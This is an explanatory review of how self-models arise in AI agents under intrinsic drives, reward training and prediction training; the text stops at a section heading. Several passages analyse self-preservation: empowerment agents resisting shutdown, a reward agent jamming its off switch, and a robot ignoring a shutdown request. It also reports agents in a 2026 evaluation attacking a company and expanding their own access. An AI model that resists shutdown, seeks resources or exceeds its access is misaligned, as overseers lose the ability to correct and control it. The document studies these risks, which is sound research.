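Some kinds of control require the agent to remember what it has done. In one of Belikov's examples, an agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and a final signal shows whether they differed. If the choices are random, each one alone gives zero bits of information about the signal, but the two together give one bit. An agent that chooses step by step can use that bit only if it keeps a record of its first choice, which is a simple action copy.

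Behaviour alone can't show whether an animal or a machine represents itself or its ability to act. In their 2013 introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues claim only that animals act as if they were maximising it. An animal that avoids fire because fire hurts keeps its ability to act, but it doesn't need to represent that ability or itself to do so.

### Whether such an agent would seek death

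The need for a boundary is clearer in a related theory, the maximum occupancy principle, which Moreno-Bote and colleagues used to drive their simulated ant. The agent maximises the variety of its future actions and states:

V = sum over t of γᵗ [H(action) + α · H(next state)]

where H(action) is the uncertainty in what the agent will do, H(next state) is the uncertainty about what follows once the state and action are known, α sets the weight of the second term, and γ discounts the future. In the simulations, death is a terminal state with one available action and nothing further to happen, so both terms are zero from then on.

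Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that real death is nothing like this. When an organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, and its material becomes more disordered. An agent that values variety should therefore find death attractive, unless it already distinguishes itself from its environment.

For example, suppose a living agent chooses evenly among four actions in a predictable world, for 2 bits per step. With γ = 0.9, its future is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 bits. If death is a terminal state, it is worth zero. But if the parts of the dead body drift unpredictably among 1,024 equally likely arrangements at every step, then with α = 1 death is worth 10 bits per step, or 100 bits in total. That is more than the 20 bits from living, so the agent should choose to die.

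With α = 0, the disorder no longer counts and death is worth zero again. Kiefer acknowledges that the theory's main experiments used this setting by default, so the objection applies to the general theory more than to those results. Even with α = 0, the agent avoids death only because the designer labelled some variables as its actions and left them with no variety after death.

The 2026 review by Moreno-Bote and colleagues does not mention Kiefer's objection, but it suggests how they might answer it. They treat terminal states, including the agent's disintegration, as a constraint that comes with having a body. They also say that states and actions are internal to the agent, even when they represent the outside world. If so, the drifting parts of a dead body are not states of the agent, and their disorder adds nothing to the agent's score. The theory would then not predict suicidal agents,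 but only because it decides in advance which states belong to the agent, which is Kiefer's point.

Kiefer calls the prior distinction a "sense of self". That seems too strong, because the calculation works if the designer draws the boundary, and the agent doesn't have to represent it.

An agent that worked out its own boundary would be better evidence. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) suggest this could happen if the agent's sensors, motors and policy were part of the simulated world, so that events there could damage or improve them. To plan well, the agent would have to keep track of whether its sensors and motors still worked. It might come to treat anything it could reliably predict and coordinate with, including other agents, as part of itself. They argue for running such simulations but do not test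 whether a boundary forms this way.

### Active inference and the dark room

In active inference, a theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, an agent acts to reduce its surprise. The agent has a model that gives each observation o a probability P(o), and its surprise at o is −log₂ P(o). The model describes what is normal for an agent of its kind. For a human, this includes a body temperature near 37 °C, so 30 °C is very surprising, and the person acts to get warm.

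To choose between plans, the agent compares their expected free energy. At each future step this is

G(plan) = E[−log₂ P(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, plan) ‖ Q(s | plan))].

The first term is the surprise the agent expects if it follows the plan. In the second, Q(s | plan) is the agent's belief about the state of the world under the plan, and Q(s | o, plan) is its belief after observing o. The KL divergence measures how much these two distributions differ, so the second term is the information the agent expects to gain. The agent favours plans with a low G, which lead to observations it considers normal or give it information. Kiefer argues that when all plans carry the same risk of abnormal observations, minimising G comes close to maximising empowerment.

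Supporters of active inference say that an agent gathers evidence for its own existence. In statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability the model assigns to the data. The agent's model describes an agent like it staying alive, and the agent increases the evidence for this model by keeping its observations probable under it. A thermostat set to 20 °C does much the same for a model in which the room is at 20 °C, so the claim doesn't by itself imply a rich self-model.

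The preferred observations resemble a self-model of character, since they define what is normal for this kind of system, but a designer usually writes them in. Kiefer says that in practice they function much like a hand-made reward, and Moreno-Bote and colleagues classify them as an extrinsic reward. Researchers who credit such an agent's self-model to an intrinsic objective would therefore have to show where the agent's preferences came from. In some versions they come from the agent's ordinary predictive model, and an agent could also learn a "self-prior" from its own past sensations.

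Using the same model for predictions and preferences makes it harder for an agent to update its self-model. When an ordinary prediction fails, the agent changes its model, but an active inference agent can also change the world to match the model. This helps an agent keep its body temperature steady, but it doesn't help a robot that has lost a leg and still models itself as having four. Kiefer allows the model itself, including its structure, to change, though typically more slowly than the agent's beliefs and actions.

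The best-known objection to the theory is the dark room. If agents avoid surprise, they should find a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens, and stay there. The usual reply is that surprise depends on what is normal under the agent's model. Suppose the model assigns probability 15/16 to being fed and 1/16 to being hungry. If staying in an empty room makes the agent hungry and going out to eat keeps it fed, the expected surprise is log₂ 16 = 4 bits for staying and log₂ (16/15) ≈ 0.09 bits for going out. In the simplest version of the theory, the agent chooses a plan with probability proportional to 2 to the power −G, where G is the plan's expected surprise, so it is 15 times as likely to go out as to stay.

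Moreno-Bote and colleagues' version of the objection avoids this reply by stocking the room with food and water. Staying now also adds 0.09 bits to G, so only the second term of G can get the agent to leave. Suppose a closed door has two equally likely possibilities behind it, and every view is equally normal under the agent's model. The agent expects to learn one bit by opening the door, which lowers G by one bit and makes opening the door twice as likely as staying. But once the agent has looked, it has nothing more to learn and no reason to open the door again.

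So the reply works as long as the agent still has something to learn about the world. Similarly, Salge and colleagues report that agents rewarded for acting predictably tend to settle in stable surroundings unless designers add something to keep their behaviour varied.

### How the drives fail over time

Curiosity can fail in a noisy world and in one the agent has fully learned. Agents rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching random noise, so a common remedy is to reward learning progress, the fall in that error. Noise gives no learning progress, at least once the agent can estimate that progress accurately. Information gain should also be zero for noise, but Moreno-Bote and colleagues point out that an agent that doesn't know the signal is noise may keep watching because it expects to learn something.

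In a world that the agent can learn completely, all these rewards fall to zero as its model improves, leaving nothing to direct its behaviour. This may be less of a problem for a self-model than it seems, because the body can change. If a robot breaks a leg, its movements become hard to predict again. The curiosity reward should return, giving the robot a reason to try out the leg and relearn what it does.

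Empowerment doesn't fade in this way, because it measures what the agent can do from its present position. Salge and colleagues count this as an advantage because the drive still guides behaviour when there is nothing new to learn. But the drive also gives the agent little reason to learn, since, as they explained in 2013, high empowerment satisfies it even if the agent knows very little about its surroundings.

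A 2014 paper on empowerment raises the problem that an agent with a poor model of some part of the world may treat the results of its actions there as noise and stay away. It then never collects the data that would correct the model. The same could happen with the agent's own body. If engineers repaired a robot's leg but the robot's model still predicted erratic results from using it, the robot might avoid using the leg and never discover that it works. An empowerment agent may therefore need a separate drive to explore if its self-model is to keep up with changes in its body.

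Empowerment can also trap an agent beside something trivial. Belikov's example is a switch with many settings. If the agent can turn the switch to any of 1,000 positions in one action, it gives the agent log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits of empowerment, over four times as much as a single step on an open floor. Two agents can trap each other in the same way by exchanging messages. If each replies predictably to any of 256 arbitrary messages, both have 8 bits of control, although the conversation achieves nothing. An occupancy agent can be trapped by a roulette wheel with so many possible bets that the agent never stops playing.

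Belikov doubts that a better-designed agent could avoid these traps, and would change the environment instead. Each action would use energy, and the agent's movements would become unreliable when its energy ran low. This would reduce its control, so it would have to leave the dial to recharge. This is a plan for experiments, with no results yet. If it works, it would also give the agent a reason to represent how much energy it has left, which is a fact about itself.

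### Self-preservation and control without a task

An agent with a rewarded goal may preserve itself as a means to that goal. An empowerment agent doesn't need a goal to have a reason to preserve itself, because it maximises its ability to act. Suppose the grid agent looks ten steps ahead on an open floor. It can reach 221 cells, so its empowerment is 7.79 bits. If engineers are about to switch it off for eight of those steps, it can act in only two, and its empowerment falls to 3.70 bits. If they are about to switch it off for ten steps or more, its empowerment is zero, the same as for a permanent shutdown. The agent would therefore resist a long maintenance break as much as a permanent shutdown, if it had an action that prevented either.

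The same calculation favours acquiring control. Money, tools and access to other systems all increase the number of outcomes an agent can bring about, whether or not it has any use for them. In practice, a short horizon or a narrow set of sensors would limit this effect. For an agent that senses only its position, money would increase the number only if it let the agent reach more places.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they think that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. An agent that values its future options should be wary of irreversible actions, but this caution would also count against accepting shutdown, which may be irreversible from the agent's point of view. If the agent depends on others, it has a reason to protect their options as well, but only for as long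 as it depends on them.

The cited experiments suggest that concern for others doesn't follow automatically from self-preservation. In one, agents that could observe a partner's needs did not help. They helped only when the partner's bodily state was part of their own drive. In another, an occupancy agent gave up some of its freedom of action so that a "pet" could move more freely, but its state representation included the pet. In both cases, the designers had extended the agent's boundary to include the other party.

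A more direct proposal is to have the machine maximise the human's empowerment instead of its own. The formula is the same, but A now stands for the person's actions and S for what the person will later sense. Suppose someone is in a corner of the grid and a robot is blocking one of the two ways out. The person can stay or take the other way, so their empowerment is 1 bit. If the robot moves aside, the person has three options, or 1.58 bits, so the robot can increase the person's empowerment without knowing where they want to go.

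This objective favours having an off switch but may not favour obeying it. Suppose a person can bring about 32 outcomes with the robot running and 8 different ones with it off. A working switch makes all 40 available, which raises the person's empowerment from 5 bits to 5.32. But when the person asks the robot to switch itself off, obeying leaves them with 8 outcomes (3 bits), while ignoring the request leaves them with 32 (5 bits). A robot that judged each action by the person's empowerment afterwards would ignore the request.

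The designer must also decide which of the person's actions and senses to count, and how far ahead to look. Control over things the person won't perceive within that horizon adds nothing to their measured empowerment. A robot could secretly sell someone's medical records and leave that person's measured empowerment unchanged for years.

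## Theory: when reward training needs a self-model

Whether training on an outside reward produces a self-model depends largely on the task, because such training changes an agent only through the reward it earns. Training tends to strengthen an agent's representation of itself when that representation helps it earn more reward, but the reward neither builds nor preserves one that has no effect on how much the agent earns.

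### A switch the agent can't see

Suppose an agent has a button that toggles a light, which is off at first. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step the light is on, but it sees neither the light nor the reward, which goes only to the training algorithm.

An agent without memory has to press with the same probability on every step. If that probability is zero, the light stays off and the agent earns nothing. If it is higher, the light is on half the time in the long run, because it is as likely to go off as to come on. So an agent without memory can't earn more than about 1/2 per step. With one bit of memory, an agent can record that it has pressed, never press again, and earn 1 on every step after the first press.

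The bit may be a simple self-model of causation, since it records what the agent did, or it may only be a clock that makes the agent press on the first step and then stop. To distinguish the two, we can give the agent a faulty motor that does the opposite of what the agent chose on one step in ten, along with an action copy that shows what it actually did. The agent with the clock now flips the light by accident and never corrects it, so its average reward falls back to 1/2 per step. The agent that tracks its actual presses always knows whether the light is on, and can choose the action that should leave it on. This works nine times out of ten, so it earns 0.9 per step, 0.4 more than the agent with the clock.

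Now suppose the reward depends on something unrelated, such as naming the colour of a screen. The light still follows the presses, and every twenty steps a panel shows the agent whether it is on. If the agent presses at random, a predictor that hasn't kept track of the presses gives the light a probability of 1/2 and loses 1 bit each time the panel shows the light's state, while one that has kept track loses nothing. Training on prediction therefore still favours keeping the record, but training on reward doesn't, because using the record doesn't affect the agent's score.

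| | Panel never shows the light | Panel shows the light later |
|---|---|---|
| Reward depends on the light | Reward favours the record | Reward and prediction both favour it |
| Reward doesn't depend on the light | Neither favours it | Prediction favours it |

An agent that learned to keep the record under the old reward might go on keeping it for a while, since the new reward doesn't penalize this either. But random variation in later updates could gradually erase what it learned, or the new task could come to use the same memory cells. Engineers also often use weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights unless training keeps them large.

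An experiment with only one version of the task could therefore mislead. If both the reward and the panel depended on the light, both kinds of training should produce the record, and the training signal would seem not to matter. If only the panel depended on the light, prediction would seem better at producing self-models in general. A fair test has to vary the training signal separately from whether self-knowledge helps the agent meet its training objective. It also has to control the agent's behaviour, because an agent with a working motor that presses once and stops gives a predictor almost nothing to track.

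An agent may not need to represent a fact about itself even when that fact affects its reward. Suppose a delivery robot has a worn wheel that slips on slopes, and ten of its routes are steep. If it learns a value for each route, it will avoid the steep ones without representing the wheel. When engineers replace the wheel, all ten values are out of date, and the robot has to retry each route to correct them. A robot that represented its grip as a single variable could revise all ten after one climb. Reward favours a separate self-model most when the same fact affects many tasks and sometimes changes. The first condition may help explain why Jhunjhunwala and colleagues found a large stable subnetwork only in robots that rotated between behaviours.

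### What competence at many goals requires

An agent that has to achieve many different goals can use much more information about its world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained.

Their environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. A world model is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. The agent's goals are sequences of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and a goal's depth n is the number of subgoals. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ whose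 error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. We give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most k times in 100 pulls, or it opens more than k times. The agent must commit to one outcome with its first move. A competent agent picks the more likely one, so if it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" as we raise k to 30, the door opens on about 30% of pulls.

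When the true probability is 1/2, the estimate from a perfect agent is within 0.1 of the truth for goals of depth 51, and within 0.05 for goals of depth 201. If an agent is guaranteed only half the best possible success rate, it needs goals of depth 101 to ensure an error of at most 0.1. So an agent that often fails can still contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. Its choices can show which action is more likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

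They also tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on longer records of random behaviour could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The experiment did not compare training signals.

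According to the theorem, if reward training makes an agent competent at many long goals, the agent's policy contains a model of what each action does. This counts against the idea that reward training, unlike prediction training, builds only habits. The model is a self-model in the thin sense that it covers the effects of the agent's actions, but it would describe the same effects whoever took those actions, and it doesn't describe what the agent will do. The term *world model* is used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes models that jointly predict observations and actions among the term's uses. Such a model would have to represent the agent's policy, but the theorem doesn't require the agent to have one.

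The hidden switch falls outside the theorem because the agent can't see the light. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments with hidden states, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. When the state is hidden, an agent may need a record of its own actions to work it out, but the recovered model is still a model of the environment.

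The environment can include the agent's own body, but the agent may misjudge rare events involving it. Suppose a robot's arm has a 1% chance of locking when it lifts something. At depth 101, the error bound for a perfect agent is 0.014, so an estimate of zero would fall within it. The robot could be very good at its tasks without representing that its arm might lock.

The theorem also assumes that the environment's rules never change, so it can't show that an agent's model would update if its body were damaged. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. They prove only that the policy determines a model, and leave open whether the agent uses that model, for example to plan.

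The good regulator theorem of 1970 is poor evidence that a drive for control produces a world model, let alone a self-model. It is often cited for the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. That policy could be to take the same action in every state. For example, a brake that is always on keeps a cart still without representing the cart.

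### An agent that can be stopped

The fact that somebody can switch an agent off matters to almost any long-term goal the agent might have. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, because an agent can rarely achieve its goal once it has been switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off. An empowerment agent can have a reason to preserve itself without any such goal, but a reward-trained agent that reasons this way needs both a goal and a model of itself as something that can be switched off.

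Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, and each step carries a 1% chance that someone will switch it off for good. It can keep working, or it can spend one step jamming the switch, with no reward and no risk of being switched off during that step.

| The agent's model | Value of working | Value of jamming the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the switch | 100 | 99 |
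| Includes the switch | 50 | 99 |

The reward is the same in both rows, but only the agent that represents itself as stoppable has a reason to jam the switch. It also needs a long horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, working is worth 9.2 to this agent and jamming the switch is worth 9.0, so it keeps working. An agent that is unsure what people want might also accept being switched off, because an attempt to switch it off is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

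Resistance to shutdown doesn't prove that an agent has a self-model. If people often switched an agent off when it entered a certain room during training, reinforcement learning would lower the value of entering that room. The agent would learn to stay out without representing why. A better test would be to show the agent an unfamiliar kind of switch in a place where nobody has ever switched it off. An agent that had only learned to avoid the room should ignore the switch, but one that understood it could be stopped might respond to it.

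An agent may protect something other than its own running process. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents had worked to improve their internet access partly because better access might be generally useful. This fits the argument that agents seek resources because they help with many different goals. Yet some agents sacrificed their own working environments to pass information to others, which makes sense if another agent could finish the job. Developers train models like these on text as well as reward, so the incident can't show which kind of training taught the agents about themselves.

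### Prediction supplies the self-model and reward uses it

Without a reward, the agent would have had no reason to jam the switch, but it could have learned through prediction that the switch existed. In his 2024 series *Intuitive Self-Models*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a similar combination of prediction and reward in the human brain. In his account, a learning algorithm in the brain builds models to predict incoming data. Some of these models come to describe the brain itself, because much of what happens in an active brain has causes inside that brain.

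Reward has a different role in this account. In the last post of the series, *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes says each thought has a valence, roughly how motivating it is, which comes ultimately from innate rewards. The brain tends to keep a thought with positive valence in mind and start planning how to make it happen, and tends to replace a thought with negative valence.

For example, someone in bed may enjoy the feel of the pillow, which is a thought about the pillow. They may also like the idea of themselves getting up, which requires a self-model. Either thought can start them planning, but elaborate plans usually involve further thoughts about oneself, such as promising oneself a coffee for reaching the station early. A person trying to quit smoking may find a cigarette attractive but dislike the thought of themselves smoking. They might still fetch one on impulse, but an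 elaborate plan to get one would keep bringing back the unpleasant thought. If this is right, an agent rewarded for long-range success would benefit from a self-model, although prediction would build it.

A self-model learned in this way can predict well and still be wrong about how the system works. In *The Active Self*, Byrnes suggests that we say something "wants" an outcome when we can't predict its exact movements but can predict where they will lead. We may not know how someone will reach for a cup of coffee, but we expect them to drink it. Similarly, people can't foresee their next idea but can often foresee what their planning will achieve, and they explain this with an inner self that wants things and causes their decisions. Byrnes argues that nothing in the brain corresponds to this self. People keep the concept, and are reluctant to give it up, because it has helped them make so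 many correct predictions.

This account relies mostly on introspection, neuroscience and reports of unusual mental states rather than on experiments that vary the training signal. Prediction gives a learner an incentive to model itself, but the learner may not succeed, and humans may also have innate wiring for self-modelling. A commenter on the last post suggested that illusions about the self come largely from modelling how other people see us. Byrnes replied that this plays almost no part in his account. If the commenter is right, self-models might depend more on social life than on predicting one's own actions.

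Byrnes also argues that a change in someone's self-model usually affects their motivation less than people expect. This seems to conflict with Hao and Ho's results, in which teaching a language model what "I" refers to greatly changed what it resisted losing. But Byrnes does allow self-models to affect motivation through associations between concepts, and Hao and Ho's training may have worked this way, by connecting the weights or the running process to ideas about self-preservation that the model had already learned. A language model also has no innate drives like hunger to keep its preferences stable.

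Engineers already combine reward training with prediction training. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained language models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 if an attempt passed the final tests and 0 if it didn't. With this reward alone, a model with 14 billion parameters improved from 35.3% to 60.3% on 100 held-out tasks, but it hardly improved at predicting the terminal's output. When they added a loss for predicting that output, success rose to 65.0% and prediction error on these tasks fell from 0.24 to 0.07.

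The result supports the claim that reward can improve behaviour without improving prediction. It doesn't contradict the world-model theorem, because the models may already have learned much about terminals from text, and they were far from competent at every goal. On a harder set of tasks, the reward-only model succeeded 5.2% of the time and the model trained on both reward and prediction 10.8%. When Shrivastava and colleagues gave the prediction loss four times its usual weight, training could collapse into producing predictable but useless output, much like staying in the dark room. They tested prediction on the results of another model's commands, so they measured what the agents knew about terminals, not about themselves.

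In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on prediction before reward. They took records of experts using websites and other tools, had the agent try different actions at each point, and trained it to predict what happened next. The agent then learned to imitate the experts. Where a reliable reward was available, reinforcement learning led to better performance after this preparation than after imitation alone. But the prediction stage included the experts' actions as well as the agent's own, and the agent didn't have to tell them apart. It could learn that an invalid date produces an error message on a booking form without representing that it had entered the date itself.

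## Experiments on small networks trained to predict

An agent can learn what its actions do without representing itself as the one acting. This distinction is hard to test in a language model, which learns about many kinds of agents from its training text before it takes any action. Ye's recurrent network has fewer than 100,000 parameters and starts with no such knowledge, so Ye could add one ingredient at a time and see what each one changed.

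The network receives four input signals, each the sum of two sine waves plus noise. Its 192 units carry their activity from step to step and never reset. In most of the experiments, its action is a single number, which the simulated world doubles and adds to the first signal.

In the first experiment, the network took no actions. Its activity settled into a regular pattern, with 95% of the variation in 5 of 192 possible dimensions, and returned to this pattern after Ye disturbed it with noise. Ye concludes that continuous prediction is enough to form stable internal structure. But Ye trained only the layer that reads a prediction out of the activity and left the recurrent weights at their random starting values, so the activity would have been the same if the network had never learned to predict.

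### Agency gain and the disconnection test

Ye next let the network's activity set the action through fixed random weights. Instead of its own action, a control network received noise with the same mean, variance and step-to-step correlation. In the disconnection test, Ye removed the action for 2,000 steps and measured how well prediction recovered. The network that had produced its own action returned to 74.8% of its earlier accuracy, and the control returned to 57.2%.

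Ye calls this result consistent with a separation between self and world, and relies on other tests to establish one. This caution is justified because the two networks had different things to predict. The first network's action was a fixed function of its own activity, so the prediction layer could in principle predict the action exactly. The control's noise was partly unpredictable, whatever its average statistics. That difference alone might explain why one network adapted better when the action stopped.

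Agency gain measures the use of the action more directly. Ye attached two predictors to the same network, one that receives the action and a "blind" one that doesn't. The gain is the blind predictor's squared error minus the first predictor's. With a trained policy, the first predictor's error was 80.7% lower than the blind one's. Ye then replaced the action with a zero in the first predictor's input, while the real action still affected the signal. That predictor's error rose 17-fold, and 142-fold in a version with chaotic signals.

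These figures are large partly because the action was big enough to dominate the signal it was added to. A high agency gain also does not show that the network has discovered its own agency, since Ye supplied the action as a labelled input. The gain was even higher, 98.8%, when the actions were random numbers that the network played no part in choosing.

### Using an action without representing it

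A predictor doesn't need to store the action if it receives the action whenever the prediction depends on it. To test whether the network stored it anyway, Ye alternated bursts of action with quiet periods and labelled each moment as "acting", "recently acted" (the 50 steps after a burst) or "quiet". After 100,000 steps of ordinary training, Ye trained the network for another 80,000 steps with an added supervised loss that pushed the recurrent weights to separate the three classes. A probe still identified only 12.3% of the "recently acted" moments. Its overall accuracy was 70%, mostly because the other two classes were easy to identify.

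Ye uses the term "encoding gap" for this difference between using an action to predict and representing it in a form that a probe can read. Making the action 50% stronger raised recall by only 1.9 points, and adding a slow running average of the network's activity raised it to at most 34%. A more complex probe did worse than the simple one, with 1.4% recall.

Recall rose to 56.5% when Ye gave the network one more input, a fading trace of its recent actions. At each step the trace keeps 95% of its old value and adds 5% of the size of the current action. The supervised loss and the amount of training were unchanged, so the improvement did not come from more training. But the trace nearly gives the network the answer. After a burst ends, it falls to about half its value in 14 steps and to 8% in 50, so an intermediate value is itself a sign of recent action.

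The trace made almost no difference to agency gain, which was 80.7% with it and 81.1% without it. This supports Ye's claim that using an action and representing it are separate abilities. It also fits the theory, because an action in these experiments affects the signal immediately, so a record of a burst that has ended does little to improve the next prediction.

It is less clear that the network could not form the record. Ye updates its activity without passing errors back through earlier steps, so it may have had little ability to learn a 50-step memory. The recall figure is also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. A probe that guessed evenly among three classes would find 33% of the "recently acted" moments, so 12.3% mainly shows that this probe seldom chose that label. And the actions in both experiments were random, so the label recorded that something had recently disturbed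 the first signal, whether or not the network had caused it.

### What the removal test measures

Ye's main evidence that a self-representation can last is the removal test, which used an earlier version of the network with three signals and a two-step delay before each action took effect. After Ye removed the supervised loss and froze the weights, the network that controlled its actions was still 94.9% accurate at classifying whether it was acting, while the control's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 53.9%. Ye infers a selection pressure under which a self-representation survives only while it helps prediction.

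But no selection could have taken place during the test. A loss affects a network only by changing its weights, so removing the loss has no effect once the weights are frozen. Forgetting through weight change can't explain the control's fall from 91.9% to 53.9% either. If its weights stayed the same, the fall must have come from the signals it received, the state of its activity or the way Ye measured accuracy.

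The control may never have represented the difference between acting and quiet periods. These periods come in stretches, and during training the classifier's weights keep adjusting to the latest labels. Suppose each stretch lasts 100 steps and the classifier takes 8 steps to adjust after a switch. It will be right 92% of the time without using any information from the network's activity, and will drop to chance as soon as its weights stop changing. This would explain the control's fall if Ye measured the 91.9% while training was still running.

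The control's noise is also a problem for Ye's explanation. According to Ye's general description of the controls, the noise still enters the signal. If it did here, it would have helped the control represent whether a burst was under way, because each value of the noise is correlated with the next. The control's representation should then have lasted too. If the noise didn't enter the signal, the input contained no sign of whether the control was "acting", and it is hard to see how the control could have reached 91.9% except by following the labels.

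Reaching 94.9% may not require much of a self-representation either. Ye notes that the "currently acting" state stays anchored in the present observation, so the classifier could be recognising the mark that the action leaves on the signal. Actions that depend on the network's own activity might leave a more regular mark than noise with the same mean and variance. Feeding each frozen network the other's signals would help show whether the difference comes from the networks or their inputs.

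A test for selection would remove the supervised loss and keep training on prediction, so that the weights could drift. Ye reports a result closer to this for the "recently acted" label. With only the prediction loss left, balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally, fell from 80% to 70%. Training on prediction therefore preserved only part of what the network had learned from the supervised loss.

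### Training a policy to have an effect

Agency gain might also serve as an intrinsic objective, since an agent that maximised it would seek actions whose effects it could detect. In Ye's most successful version, the network considers four actions at each step and takes the one for which its two predictors' outputs differ most. Over five runs, this produced varied actions and an average agency gain of 84% of the blind predictor's error.

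When Ye instead adjusted the policy's weights directly to increase agency gain, the action locked at a nearly constant value and the gain disappeared. In the linear formula, agency gain is c² · Var(a), so an action that never varies produces no gain. For example, if the action switches unpredictably between +1 and −1 and the world doubles it, the gain is 2² × 1 = 4. The gain falls to zero if the action is always +1, because the blind predictor learns to add 2 every time. The policy probably locks because a larger action increases the disagreement at first, which pushes the action to its limit before the blind predictor adapts.

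A policy trained to reduce prediction error failed in a similar way. On a two-dimensional grid, the network came to choose nearly the same direction at every step because repetitive actions are easy to predict, which is a small version of the dark room problem. Both policies removed the varied behaviour from which a network could learn what it causes.

The order of training also mattered. Ye got the most reliable results by training perception first on random actions and the policy afterwards, which raised recall of "recently acted" to 66.3%. When both trained together, the results depended heavily on the learning rate. Ye attributes this to the changing policy, which keeps changing the data that perception has to learn from.

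### How much weight these results can bear

All of these results come from one independent researcher working with toy signals. Ye reports variation across several runs only for the comparison of ways to choose actions, and corrected that comparison after the first version because its figures for direct training were confounded. In a forum post, *When does a predictive system learn it's the one predicting?*, Ye counts 40 controlled experiments, while the paper is organised around six stages and twelve failed ideas, so Ye could have selected the clearest results. Ye also writes in the post that learning perception and action together failed in every configuration, but acknowledges in the paper that it can succeed under favourable conditions.

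The study's design is the more serious limit on what it shows about which training signal produces a self-model. Wherever the network had a readable representation of its own acting, Ye had trained it with supervised labels. Ye trained no networks on reward. The experiments therefore suggest that prediction can make use of an agent's action, but they don't show that prediction alone produces a readable self-model, or that reward would do any worse.

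In the one partial replication, *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, Han (2026) started from Ye's released code and rebuilt the two predictors in an agent that chooses between a safe action and one that is comfortable now but harmful later. Across 40 runs, two versions of this agent had almost the same agency gain, 0.825 and 0.828. Both avoided the harmful action while they could consult a memory of past episodes. When Han erased that memory, one version still avoided the harmful action in every run and the other in none.

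The successful version had an additional learning rule, which changed its long-term preferences in proportion to

ownership × agency × salience

so that an event counted only if it belonged to the agent, resulted from its action and mattered to its welfare. Han concludes that detecting one's own agency has no lasting effect on behaviour unless it also drives slow learning. That is plausible, but the experiment makes it almost inevitable, because the other version had nowhere to store a preference except the memory that Han erased. The rule also depends on a measure of harm that Han defined. This is close to an extrinsic reward, so the lasting behaviour can't be credited to prediction alone.

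### Networks that predict their own activity

A network can also learn to predict itself without acting at all. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, and gave them the auxiliary task of predicting some of their own internal activity. The training loss was

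loss = w₁ · (classification error) + w₂ · (1/n)‖â − a‖²

where a is the activity of n chosen units, â is the network's prediction of it, and the two weights set the balance between the tasks.

Self-prediction made the networks simpler. The weights in the final layer clustered more tightly around zero, and the estimated number of parameters that matter fell, in most cases by more when self-prediction counted for more in training. Each version was run ten times. Accuracy hardly changed on digits and photographs and rose slightly on film reviews, but the smallest digit networks stopped learning their main task when self-prediction counted for too much.

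Premakumar and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the network can change both its prediction and the activity it is predicting, so it can make itself easier to predict. In the extreme case, a network whose activity never changed would predict itself perfectly but represent nothing, and only the classification task prevents this.

Low error on this task is weak evidence of a self-model. In the digit and review networks, the output layer receives the activity it has to predict, so it could succeed by copying its input. The networks take no actions, so the task doesn't require them to predict what they will cause or do next. Because the comparison networks had no auxiliary task, the experiment can't show that self-prediction simplifies a network more than predicting something else would.

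Later work has extended the idea more than repeated it. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* trains a network to predict how an intervention on its internal structure will change its function. This is a better test of self-knowledge because the network can't pass it by copying its current activity.

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested the related idea that self-prediction makes a network easier for others to understand. They used transformers, which emphasise some parts of their input over others, a process called attention. They trained some of their image classifiers to predict their own attention as well, with this task making up 5% of the training objective. They then fixed most of each network's weights and trained the rest to distinguish another network's real attention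 patterns from scrambled ones. The self-predicting networks were better at this, and their own patterns were easier for other networks to recognise.

A separate experiment ruled out the networks' added complexity as the explanation. But the self-predicting networks also passed their attention through an extra stage that could boost or suppress parts of it, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the patterns after that stage. The patterns may have been easier to recognise because of this stage rather than because the network had learned to predict itself. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) builds a similar component into transformers and reports faster learning, but doesn't repeat the recognition test.

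### Reward-trained agents with a model of their own attention

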